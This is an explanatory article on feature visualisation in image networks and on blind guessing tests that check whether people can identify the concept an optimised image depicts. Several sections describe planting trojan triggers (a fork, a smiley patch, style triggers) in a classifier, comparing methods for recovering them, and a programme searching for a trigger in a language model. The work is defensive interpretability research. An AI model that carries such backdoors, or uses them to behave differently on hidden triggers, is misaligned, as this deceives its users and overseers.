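# Testing feature visualisations by asking people to guess the hidden concept

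## What is a feature visualisation, and why ask people to guess what it shows?

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image intended to show what some part of a neural network responds to. To make one, researchers pick a feature inside a trained network, start with random noise, and use optimisation to alter the pixels little by little until the feature responds strongly. The resulting images are often dreamlike, and somebody still has to decide what they depict. In a blind identification test, participants who don't know the target concept look at the image and either name what they see or pick an answer from a list, and the experimenter counts how often they are right. The guesser is usually a person, but a vision-language model (one that processes images and text together) can take the person's place.

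Feature visualisation has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes feature visualisation as the same search for a "preferred stimulus". It has one large advantage over the cat experiment, because a researcher with access to the network can calculate how changing any pixel would change the response.

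### Units, directions and features

An image network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit turns the output of the layer below into one number, its activation. Most of this research uses convolutional networks, where the units studied are usually channels. A channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so it has one activation per position. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, optimised images for successive layers of a small image classifier. The images for early layers showed edges and fine textures, those for middle layers showed grids and spirals, and those for later layers showed forms resembling fur, eyes and flowers.

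A single unit often responds to several different things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which became a standard reference for the method, shows a unit that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. No single picture can sum it up, however good the visualisation method.

This is one reason to look at directions as well as units. At one position, the activations of a layer with $n$ units are $n$ numbers, which define a point in an $n$-dimensional activation space. Each unit is one axis of that space, and a weighted combination of units is another direction. When Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit and optimised for the sum, they got a black and white mosaic. They also found that random directions often looked interpretable, though less often than single units did, and admitted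 that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". A later attempt to find such directions uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, in the hope that each direction will have one meaning, whereas a unit can have several.

### Making the image

Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen feature when the input is the image $x$. Activation maximisation, the standard way to make a feature visualisation, looks for

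$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big),$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image departs from what natural images are like. The search goes by gradient ascent. The researcher fills $x_0$ with random pixels, runs it through the network and reads off the activation. A backward pass through the network then gives the gradient: for every pixel, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the activation. Each pixel moves a small step in the helpful direction, less whatever the penalty demands:

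$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the step sizes. The loop repeats until the activation reaches a threshold or it hits a step limit; Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps. Training a network uses the same calculus to change its weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The procedure guarantees only a local maximum, so another starting image may in principle lead to a different one.

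Without the penalty, this mostly fails. Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of a classifier and got an image that the classifier labelled a bell pepper but that looks like coloured static to a person. Their image had about 150,000 adjustable numbers, and nothing in $a(x)$ favours the tiny fraction of settings that resemble photographs. The network's construction seems to add to the noise. Many networks have steps that skip or merge neighbouring positions, and Olah and colleagues point out that these steps imprint checkerboard patterns on the gradient, though they do not claim to understand the noise fully. They also connect the noise with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer.

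So researchers add an image prior, meaning any constraint that pushes the result towards natural-looking images. The simplest is smoothing, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image slightly at each step. Both methods suppress the static, but also legitimate edges.

With random shifts, the procedure moves, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so only patterns that survive such changes can build up. This weakens fine checkerboard patterns that depend on exact alignment with the network's filters, but a dog's face is still recognisable after moving a few pixels. The 2017 recipe shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

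Frequency-space parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and the optimiser adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. Photographs have most of their energy in the coarse waves, so after a suitable rescaling, a step of a given size changes the broad layout much more than the fine detail. In Zhu and Cangelosi's version, each pass converts the waves into an image, applies a random transformation, measures the activation and passes the gradient back to the waves. Changing the variables doesn't change which images score best, only the path the optimiser takes towards them. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different local maxima.

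Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, build the image as a sum of components at many resolutions, from 8 by 8 pixels up to 448 by 448, and apply random shifts and noise to the total. Other researchers search only among the outputs of a trained image generator, which gives the most photographic results but leaves it unclear how much of the picture came from the generator. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, report that established methods still produce repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on large modern networks. Their method matches the distribution of activations that real images produce, instead of maximising activation.

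### Four targets

The same loop can serve several targets, and it matters for a guessing test which one the researcher chose.

The most familiar target is an output class such as "banana". A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising the raw score instead of the probability, possibly because the easiest way to raise a probability is to make the other classes less likely. For an inner unit, $a(x)$ is the activation of one channel in a middle layer, typically averaged over positions. For a sparse-autoencoder direction, $a(x)$ is the strength of that direction in the layer's activations.

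A concept vector starts from a word. Wybitul and colleagues gave the word "Jupiter" to Gemma 3, a vision-language model, recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. What remains is a direction $v$ that stands for whatever is distinctive about "Jupiter" at that layer. They then optimised an image so that its own representation $r(x)$ at the same layer would point the same way, as measured by cosine similarity:

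$$\frac{r(x)\cdot v}{\lVert r(x)\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is a more demanding target than a single unit's activation because it falls if the image also produces a lot of activity in unrelated directions. A unit's activation can rise regardless of activity in the rest of the layer.

Guesses about a class or concept vector can be checked against its known label, but an inner unit or sparse-autoencoder direction has no label, so someone must first work out what the feature is. Even a known label can be incomplete. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) visualised a network's "dumbbell" class and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without an arm. A participant who answered "arm" would be marked wrong, even though the answer partly describes what the network learned.

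### Why not use photographs?

A simpler way to find out what a feature responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate it most. But photographs contain many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues note that if the strongest image shows a bird on a branch, one cannot tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Optimisation adds only what raises the activation, so in principle it separates what the unit responds to from the things that usually appear with it.

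Synthetic images also mislead. A single optimised image shows an extreme case, and often just one facet of the feature. Olah and colleagues give the example of a unit whose image looks like the top of a dog's head. When they optimised several images for the same unit to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all had a fur texture. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar texture.

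*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives a more radical example, taken from Huszár. Suppose a unit responds to random static, in which each pixel departs from mid-grey by a random amount. The most probable image of this kind has no departures, so the optimiser may produce a plain grey square, which looks like none of the images that activate the unit in practice. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) also found evidence that networks process synthetic images quite differently from natural ones. An optimised image is therefore a hypothesis about the feature, and it needs checking.

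### Early history

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, and they fixed the overall size of the pixel values (the norm of $x$) instead of adding a penalty. They were surprised that nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern. This was no longer true with 20-by-20-pixel patches. They preferred activation maximisation to two rival techniques, but conceded that they had no objective measure and judged by how the results looked.

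Others soon used the method on whole classes, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) visualised convolutional image classifiers. The method became more widely known in June 2015, when Mordvintsev and colleagues published *Inceptionism* on Google's research blog. They generated images of single classes from noise. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to, which turned clouds into birds and filled leaves with insects. Two weeks later they published example code in *DeepDream* (2015), and most people know the technique by that name.

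In their 2017 article, Olah and colleagues combined random transformations with frequency-space parameterisation and published images for every channel of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier. Olah and Satyanarayan's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announced Lucid, a software library that let anyone make such images.

### Why the guesser should not know the answer

Throughout this history, the people who judged the images were mostly the people who had made them. This is a problem because knowing what an image is meant to show changes what a person sees in it.

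In *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, Flounders, González-García and colleagues (2019) showed eighteen people 33 Mooney images, which are photographs reduced to pure black and white until the subject is hard to make out. Participants consistently reported recognising 34 per cent of the images at first, and 87 per cent after seeing the original photographs. Repeated viewing alone did not help, and the gain was much weaker when the photograph did not match the image, so mere suggestion does not explain the result. The experiment shows that an informed viewer's "I can see it" is poor evidence about what an uninformed viewer would see. It does not show that knowledge makes people see things that are absent, because the subjects really were in the pictures.

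People are also bad at correcting for this. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) reviews experiments in which participants who already knew what a covered or blurred picture showed overestimated how easily someone who didn't know would identify it. This bias, usually called the curse of knowledge, persists even when experimenters warn people about it or pay them to avoid it. None of these experiments used feature visualisations, but a researcher looking at smeared orange stripes in a file named "tiger" is in much the same position. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test for the researcher, and say that an evocative picture can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful.

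Another difficulty comes from the way researchers develop the methods. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new priors because earlier ones had "produced less recognizable images". Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) remark in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that the images can be "equal parts art and engineering as they are science". An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that while the optimiser adjusts pixels to raise an activation, researchers adjust the optimiser, keeping the changes that make the images more intelligible to them. They don't fix the procedure in advance, as a psychologist would when preregistering an experiment. If researchers select a method because its output looks meaningful, that appearance is weak evidence that the network's features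 are meaningful. The priors might even remove fine-grained patterns that the network uses on real photographs; according to the essay, no one has ruled this out.

The tuning was reasonable, since people learn little from coloured static and exploratory work is a necessary first step, according to the essay itself. But researchers eventually have to move from exploration to a test that the images could fail. Blind identification is such a test, because the guesser has no file name as a clue and the experimenter can count the wrong guesses. It doesn't remove the effect of the tuning, though. An image prior that turns vague shapes into crisp animals will also make a naive guesser more likely to say "animal", whatever the feature responds to.

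## How is a blind guessing test designed and scored?

A score of 50% may be strong evidence in one test and no better than chance in another. This depends on what the experimenters decide before anyone sees an image: what counts as a right answer, how people may respond, which images they see, and what score to expect from someone who learns nothing from the images.

### Where the right answer comes from

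Experimenters can know the right answer by planting it in the network. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) retrained an image classifier on altered data so that, for instance, it tended to label photographs containing a fork "cicada". Such a planted link between a trigger and a wrong output is called a trojan. If someone then visualises the "cicada" output, the experimenter can check whether guessers identify the fork. This ground truth is still imperfect. The fork changed the label in only 30.8 per cent of test photographs, compared with 95.8 per cent for a smiley-face sticker, so the network had learned the fork less thoroughly. The "cicada" output also presumably still responds to cicadas, so an image of the insect would be faithful to the network but count as a miss.

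When a vector is derived from text, the correct answer is the word it came from. Wybitul and colleagues used a list of over 100 words, including "giraffe" and "kettle" but also "philosophy" and "refusing". It isn't obvious what a correct image of refusing would look like, and the experimenter can't assume that the vector contains anything visual, because the test is meant to find out whether it does.

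When the visualised unit is a classifier output, its class label can serve as the answer, but a test on output units doesn't have to ask for the label. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which tests a visualisation method called MACO, used output units but had participants say only which of two query images the machine favoured.

Inner units and sparse-autoencoder directions have no label, so one solution is to score guesses against the network's activations instead of a name. The experimenter runs two new photographs through the network, records which one activates the unit or direction more, and asks participants to predict the result from the visualisation. Borowski and colleagues built their test this way.

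Another solution is to collect descriptions and score them without an answer key. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants an optimised image, nine photographs that activated the feature, and heat maps of where it was active, and asked for a short description. They scored plausibility by comparing each description with the active regions of the photographs using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They scored agreement by comparing different people's descriptions of the same feature. Neither score can show that a description is correct. A whole group may write "dog" for a unit that responds to fur, and "dog" may well get a high plausibility score from CLIP. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an external model has its own biases and does not directly measure the truth.

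### Who has to be blind

The target can leak to the guesser, for example through an earlier trial about the same concept. Casper and colleagues compared several methods on the same 12 trojans, so they gave each method's survey to a separate group of 100 people and barred anyone from taking two. Borowski and colleagues repeated some trials at the end of a session to check consistency, and many participants said they remembered those trials.

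If a model does the guessing, it should be different from the one under study, because an optimiser can find patterns that exploit quirks of one network and are less likely to work on another. Wybitul and colleagues optimised their images on Gemma 3 and showed them to GPT-5.

The person who picks the images should also not know the answer, or should follow a rule that doesn't use it. A researcher who knows that the target is a fork will be drawn to images with prongs. Casper and colleagues generated 100 images for each combination of trojan and method and kept the ten with the best optimisation scores, a rule anyone could apply without knowing the target.

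The grader must know the target to compare answers with it, but needn't know which method or control condition produced the image, or see the image at all. In Wybitul and colleagues' test, another model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers from a prompt containing the question, the answer and the target word. A human grader who could also see the image would be prone to the curse of knowledge, and might accept "something furry" for "squirrel".

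### How the guesser answers

In free naming, the guesser answers in their own words. Wybitul and colleagues asked, "What is in the image if you had to guess? One word." They also ran a version with a category hint, asking what animal or what season was in the image. The hint made a large difference for most categories.

In a forced-choice test, the guesser picks from a fixed set of answers. Casper and colleagues gave eight options: the true trigger and seven foils. They chose foils similar to the trigger in colour or meaning to make the task moderately hard. The options were words when the trigger was an everyday object, such as a fork, and pictures otherwise.

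In a matching task, participants see the visualisations as reference images and decide which of two query images belongs with them. They don't have to name the feature, so the task also works for features that have no name. However, success is weaker evidence that people understand a feature, because they can notice that the references and one of the queries share a yellow and black pattern without knowing what it is. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a harder version in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Both queries were copies of the same photograph, with a grey-brown or similarly plain square covering a different part of each, and participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more.

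The difficulty of a multiple-choice test depends on the options. Borowski and colleagues deliberately made their test easy by taking the query images from the two extremes of the unit's activation. A score of 80 per cent on that test is weak evidence of how people would do with two photographs that activate the unit to a similar degree.

### Choosing the concepts and the images

If researchers test only the features with the most attractive visualisations, the score applies to those features and not to the network as a whole. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, drew 84 units at random from each network. They picked a layer first and then a unit within it, because convolutional networks usually have more units in later layers, and drawing from all units at once would have favoured those layers. Random selection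 matters less when the concepts come from a word list, but the choice of words then affects the average score. For example, a list of ten animals and ten school subjects gives a different average from a list of twenty animals.

The number of images per concept also affects the score, because with nine or ten the guesser can look for what they have in common. Borowski and colleagues compared one reference image with nine, and participants tended to do better with nine. Selecting which images to show also changes what the score means. Saying that people recognise the best ten of 100 attempts is a weaker claim about a method than saying they recognise its first attempt, though it may be more useful if computing time is plentiful.

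### Practice trials and attention checks

Optimised images look strange and participants in online studies are often in a hurry, so the tests include practice trials and attention checks. In their 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues had people repeat blocks of four practice trials until they got all four right. Eighteen real trials followed, mixed with three catch trials that had an obvious answer. The researchers had fixed five checks before collecting data, including a minimum time and, to exclude people who always click on the same side, a minimum variety of choices. In Borowski and colleagues' catch trials, one of the query images was a copy of a reference image, which is a good check because spotting the copy takes attention but no skill at reading visualisations.

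Excluding people for their results on the real trials is riskier. The MACO experiment had 191 participants, and the researchers dropped 17 who scored significantly below chance, at the 5 per cent level. If everyone had been guessing, at most about ten people would have scored that low. Some of the 17 therefore seem to have misread the question and consistently picked the wrong image, which would be a fair reason to drop them. But the images may have misled some of them, and those low scores would be real failures of the method. The rule also removes unlucky guessers while keeping lucky ones, which raises the average score.

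Whether participants get feedback also affects the score. Borowski and colleagues told participants after every trial whether they had been right, and lay participants said this helped them learn new strategies. In their 2021 study, Zimmermann and colleagues gave feedback only during practice. Participants who get feedback throughout may learn something about which photographs tend to be correct, regardless of what the visualisation shows.

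### Grading free answers

Wybitul and colleagues' list of concepts includes "autumn" and "T-rex", so a grader has to decide whether "fall" and "dinosaur" count as correct guesses. Synonyms should clearly count. Near misses are harder to judge, and a grader who decides on them after seeing the answers can easily be generous to a favoured method. The rules should therefore be written down beforehand.

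Wybitul and colleagues' rubric gives 1 if the answer mentions the target, explicitly or in a way that is clear from the question and answer together, and 0 otherwise. An answer that also mentions other things still gets 1, but guessers are told to use one word, so they can't score by listing ten animals. The rubric leaves the scoring of "dinosaur" to the grader's judgement. A guesser who reads the target word in the image also gets 1, and some of the optimised images did contain writing.

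Reporting both a strict score and a lenient one is better than choosing between them, as long as each has its own chance level, because a guesser who knows nothing will also be right more often if any large cat counts as "lion".

### Chance level and the guess-corrected score

The chance level, $c$, is the success rate expected from a guesser who gets no information from the visualisation. If the guesser chooses purely at random among $m$ options, $c = 1/m$.

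Suppose that guessers recognise the concept in a fraction $k$ of trials and guess at random in the rest. The overall success rate $p$ is then

$$p = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p-c}{1-c}.$$

This $k$ is the guess-corrected score. It is 0 at chance, 1 for perfect performance, and negative below chance. The model behind it is crude, since people can often rule out some of the options, but the score makes tests with different numbers of options roughly comparable.

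The last column gives the probability of getting at least 10 of 20 concepts right by random guessing, if the 20 guesses are independent.

| Options | Chance level | Guess-corrected score | Probability of 10 or more by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | about 0.59 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.33 | about 0.014 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.43 | about 0.00005 |

With two options the result is no evidence at all. With four, luck is an unlikely explanation.

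However, $1/m$ is often the wrong value for $c$. Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 experiment had two options, yet people who saw no visualisation chose correctly 60 per cent of the time, presumably because they could tell which square covered something important. People who saw optimised images chose correctly 67 per cent of the time. If $c$ is 0.5, their guess-corrected score is 0.34, but with the measured 0.6 it falls to about 0.18. Colin and colleagues also found rates above 50 per cent in a two-option test after replacing the strongly activating reference images with uninformative ones. Participants still saw the images that activated the unit least, so they could rule out a query that resembled those.

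Free naming has no $1/m$ to begin with. It is tempting to say that the guesser could have named any of thousands of things, so chance is practically zero. But people don't draw their guesses evenly from the dictionary. If a guesser who ignores the image gives answer $a$ with probability $q(a)$, and a fraction $t(a)$ of the test's concepts have $a$ as their correct answer, then

$$c = \sum_a q(a)\,t(a).$$

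Wybitul and colleagues' ten animals include a dog. Someone who says "dog" every time would be right about one time in ten, and more often if the list had several breeds and the rubric accepted "dog" for any of them. The value of $c$ therefore depends on the guesser's habits, the list and the rubric. A hint raises $c$ further. Wybitul and colleagues argue that chance is negligible even with hints, because most categories have dozens or hundreds of possible answers. This is reasonable for cities, but the list includes all four seasons, so someone told that the answer is a season would be right 25 per cent of the time by guessing at random.

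The experimenter can estimate $c$ by grading each answer against the targets of the other images in the test. If people often guess "dog" regardless of the image, this shuffled score will reflect that.

### Many participants do not make up for few concepts

If people guess six of a method's concepts correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other six 10 per cent of the time, the method's average score is 50 per cent. If 100 people each judge all 12 concepts, random variation in their 1,200 answers contributes less than one percentage point of standard error, so the average looks very precise.

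But suppose the question is how the method does on concepts in general, of which these 12 are a sample. Each concept's score is 40 points from the average, which gives a standard deviation across concepts of about 42 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{12}$ gives a standard error of about 12 points. A different dozen could easily have contained eight easy concepts, or four. In general, when $N$ people all judge $K$ concepts,

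$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{s_{\text{concepts}}^2}{K} + \frac{s_{\text{people}}^2}{N} + \frac{s_{\text{rest}}^2}{KN},$$

where the $s$ terms are the spread between concepts, the spread between people, and whatever variation is left. More people shrink only the last two terms. To get the standard error in this example down to 5 points, the experimenter would need about 70 concepts.

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) says that researchers seldom take the sampling of stimuli into account, despite numerous warnings. Wolsiefer explains that if they ignore it, their results generalise only to new participants who see exactly the same stimuli. Analysing the data once by participant and once by stimulus helps, but according to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, it still doesn't keep false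 positives at the stated rate. The correct model treats participants and stimuli as random samples at the same time. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) adds that using too few stimuli can also make it unclear what an experiment measured. In a guessing test, for example, success with one tiger might only show that participants recognised stripes.

Published tests differ in what their error estimates measure. Casper and colleagues say that their standard error is at most 0.05, which is right for the 100 people who answered about one trojan with one method. It does not cover how a method's average might change with other trojans, and they acknowledge that 12 trojans is a small number. Borowski and colleagues' error bars show variation between participants. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated theirs across units, which is better for a claim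 about a whole network. Wybitul and colleagues collected ten answers per image, but ten answers from the same model about one giraffe still cover only one animal. If people or models always recognise five of ten animals and never the other five, the standard error across animals is about 17 percentage points.

Colin and colleagues tested the trade-off between the number of units and the number of judgements per unit. They collected judgements on 80 units, then simulated smaller experiments by discarding data. With 30 units, the average score varied by 0.014 between simulations, on a scale from 0 to 1. With all 80 units but only three judgements of a single image for each, it varied by 0.028. With 60 units it varied by only 0.006, but this understates the variation to expect from a sample that size, since any 60 of the 80 units will have an average close to that of all 80. They chose to test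 many features with few judgements each.

None of this matters if the claim is only about the concepts in the test. It matters less when comparing two methods on the same concepts, because taking the difference for each concept cancels out much of the variation in difficulty.

### Controls

A good test has conditions in which a faithful visualisation could not be the reason for success.

In the no-image condition, participants see the question and the options but no visualisation. If they score above $1/m$, the options contain clues to the answer. In Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 experiment, the rule of choosing the copy with its main object uncovered was right about 63 per cent of the time. Free naming has no options, but asking people to name an unseen animal shows which animals they tend to name.

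As a control, the guesser gets the answer options for the fork with an image optimised for another concept. Unlike the no-image condition, this keeps the images' strange style, so it tests whether any such image would lead people to the same answer. Casper and colleagues suspected a related problem with one method, whose noise-like images may have looked slightly more like the right answer than like the wrong options.

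As a control, the experimenter runs the same optimiser and image prior on an untrained network with random weights. If guessers still see convincing animals in the images, the animals came from the prior or from the guessers' imagination. This control is most important when the prior is a trained image generator.

People's scores with photographs of the concept, or with photographs that strongly activate the unit, show how well people can do at the task. If nobody can name "philosophy" from photographs chosen to illustrate it, failure with an optimised image is little evidence about the quality of that image. Photographs are also a baseline for optimised images to beat, because they are easier to get. In Borowski and colleagues' test, photographs worked better than optimised images.

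Control groups need the same treatment as the other groups, which can be difficult. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues could not require the no-image group to practise until they made no mistakes, because the practice trials had no obvious right answer without reference images. The practice trials therefore screened participants in the other groups but not in this one, which may explain a little of the gap between 60 and 67 per cent.

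## Can people identify a concept that was planted in a network?

Researchers who plant a trojan in a network know the right answer to a guessing test because they chose the trigger. They can also add the trigger to photographs the network has never seen and count how often the label changes. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, a call for entries to a contest described below, says that researchers can use known triggers to tell whether an interpretation is "causally correct".

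A search through existing photographs will reveal a trojan's trigger only if some of them contain it, whereas an optimiser can in principle synthesise the trigger from scratch. Casper and colleagues therefore see finding trojans as a model of practical debugging, where a fault may appear only on inputs that nobody has tried.

However, planting a trigger gives ground truth only about which input leads to which output, not about which units inside the network represent the trigger. The network might represent a fork with one unit or with a pattern across hundreds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes an attempt to find a planted trigger inside a language model. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of one model with a trojan and one without, then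 checked whether the trigger word changed the set of active directions more in the first model. In several layers it seemed to, but harmless inputs produced the same difference, so the researchers could not conclude that any direction represented the trojan.

### Twelve triggers and nine methods

Casper and colleagues planted their 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Four triggers were patches, small pictures pasted onto a photograph (a smiley face, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry). Four were styles, which gave the whole photograph the look of another picture (a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain). The last four were natural objects already in the scene (a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a doughnut).

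The patches changed the label in 92 to 98 per cent of test photographs and the styles did so in 82 to 100 per cent, but the natural objects did so in only 31 to 43 per cent. Half of the patches and styles worked on any photograph, and the rest only on photographs of one class. The green star, for example, made the network label wallets as orangutans but was not meant to affect anything else. The researchers chose triggers that most people would easily recognise, such as a strawberry, so unfamiliarity can't explain a failure to identify them.

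They compared nine methods. Four are feature visualisations in the usual sense, which maximise the activation of a unit. Two of these visualise the target, the output unit for the wrong label, and two visualise inner units. In each pair, one uses the frequency-space parameterisation and the other uses a CPPN, a small network that turns a pixel's coordinates into its colour. With a CPPN, the optimiser adjusts the small network's weights instead of the pixels.

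The other five come from research on attacking networks and detecting trojans. TABOR reconstructs a trigger with penalties on its size. The adversarial patch method optimises a small square so that the network mislabels random photographs when the square is pasted onto them. Two further methods do the same but get the square from a trained image generator. One adjusts the generator's internal activations, and the other retrains the generator. The ninth method, SNAFUE, takes such squares, searches about 265,000 real images for ones that produce similar activations in the network, and keeps the ten that best fool the classifier. Participants therefore saw real pictures for this method.

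A different group of 100 people took the survey for each of the nine methods, and a tenth group of 100 saw the images from all nine together, for a total of 1,000 participants. The survey had eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

### What people recognised

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The averages by type follow from the scores that Casper and colleagues report for each trigger.

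| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner units, frequency space | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target output, frequency space | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target output, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Generator, adjusted activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Generator, retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
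| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No method reached 50 per cent. The best single one scored 47, and the group with all the images scored 49, which is a guess-corrected score of

$$\frac{0.49-0.125}{1-0.125}\approx 0.42.$$

This average combines very different results. By the same formula, the group that saw everything scored about 0.78 on natural objects, 0.52 on patches and slightly below zero on styles.

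Results for single triggers are even more extreme. All 100 people who saw the sandwich images from the retrained generator chose the sandwich. For the fork, 98 out of 100 people were right with images from the other generator method, but only one out of 100 was right with images from the retrained generator. With the CPPN images of the target output, 97 people identified the smiley face and one identified the strawberry. These differences seem hard to predict, as Casper and colleagues also say.

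They conclude that researchers should use several methods together. They acknowledge that the combined group's lead was not statistically significant, so the averages provide little support for this. A better argument is that the methods fail on different triggers. For each of the eight patches and natural objects, at least 69 out of 100 people succeeded with the best method for that trigger. Someone who knew the best method for every trigger, including the styles, would have averaged 72 per cent. But the participants who saw 90 images didn't know which ten to trust. Only 45 of them recognised the doughnut, compared with 86 in the group that saw only the retrained generator's images.

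The ranking of the better methods is also uncertain. The best generator method beat the CPPN images of the target output by 10 points, but the standard error of that difference is also about 10 points if the 12 triggers are treated as a sample. Another dozen triggers could easily reverse the order. The same method's 36-point lead over frequency-space images of the target is much more convincing, with a standard error of about 11 points.

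### Why inner units did worse

With a CPPN, images of inner units scored 24 per cent and images of the target output scored 37 per cent. With the frequency-space parameterisation, both scored 12 per cent, which is chance, so the whole difference between inner units and the target output comes from the CPPN images.

To choose the inner units, Casper and colleagues ran ordinary photographs through the network and doubled the activation of each unit in the next-to-last layer. They kept the ten units for which doubling raised the wrong label's score most, and made an image for each. They think this worked badly because the network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern across several units, and because many of the ten units respond to things that have little to do with the trigger.

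The selection procedure may have made this worse. The last layer of a ResNet-50 computes each class score as a weighted sum, so doubling a unit's activation adds its usual contribution a second time. This favours units that are often active in ordinary photographs, and a unit that responded mainly to forks would be inactive in most of them. The standard software also sometimes failed to optimise the inner units and returned a plain grey image. So the result is evidence against this way of using inner units, but weaker evidence that inner units can't reveal a trigger.

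### Why styles failed

Across the nine methods, people identified the styles 14 per cent of the time. This can't be because the network learned the styles weakly, since they changed its label about as reliably as the patches did, and far more reliably than the natural objects. The methods that optimise a whole image did no better than those that optimise a small square, even though a small square is an awkward way to show a change that affects the whole photograph.

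In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, their report on the later contest, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) suggest another possible explanation, that these triggers are too hard for people to interpret at all. Showing a group of people photographs in the jaguar style and asking which option the photographs resemble would help to decide between the explanations, but none of the ten surveys did this.

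TABOR's 27 per cent on styles is probably not a partial success. Its images essentially resemble random noise, yet 45 of 100 people picked the jellybeans. Random choice would give about 12 or 13, with a standard error of 3, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Casper and colleagues suspect that the images happened to resemble the correct picture. Nobody picked the jellybeans after seeing SNAFUE's images, which would happen about twice in a million surveys if people chose at random. Something in the images or options led people to a wrong option. A score far from 12.5 per cent therefore shows that people's choices followed a pattern, but not that they recognised the trigger.

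The high scores on natural objects are less likely to be accidents of this kind, because three different methods averaged over 70 per cent. However, all three are good at showing whole objects, since two use an image generator trained on photographs and the third uses real pictures. The answer options for these triggers were also words, whereas those for patches and styles were pictures. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the trigger type, the method and the kind of option.

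### Can a model replace the human guessers?

Surveys of 1,000 people are expensive, so Casper and colleagues gave the same questions to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They measured each visualisation's similarity to all eight options and converted the similarities into confidences that add up to one. They compared the visualisation with words when the trigger was a natural object and with images otherwise.

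CLIP's average confidence in the correct option ranged from 6 to 21 per cent across the nine methods, with an overall average of 13 per cent, about the level of chance. People averaged 29 per cent. CLIP did well on a few combinations of trigger and method, mostly for the clownfish and the sandwich, but was much less consistent than people. Casper and colleagues concluded that human trials were still the best standard.

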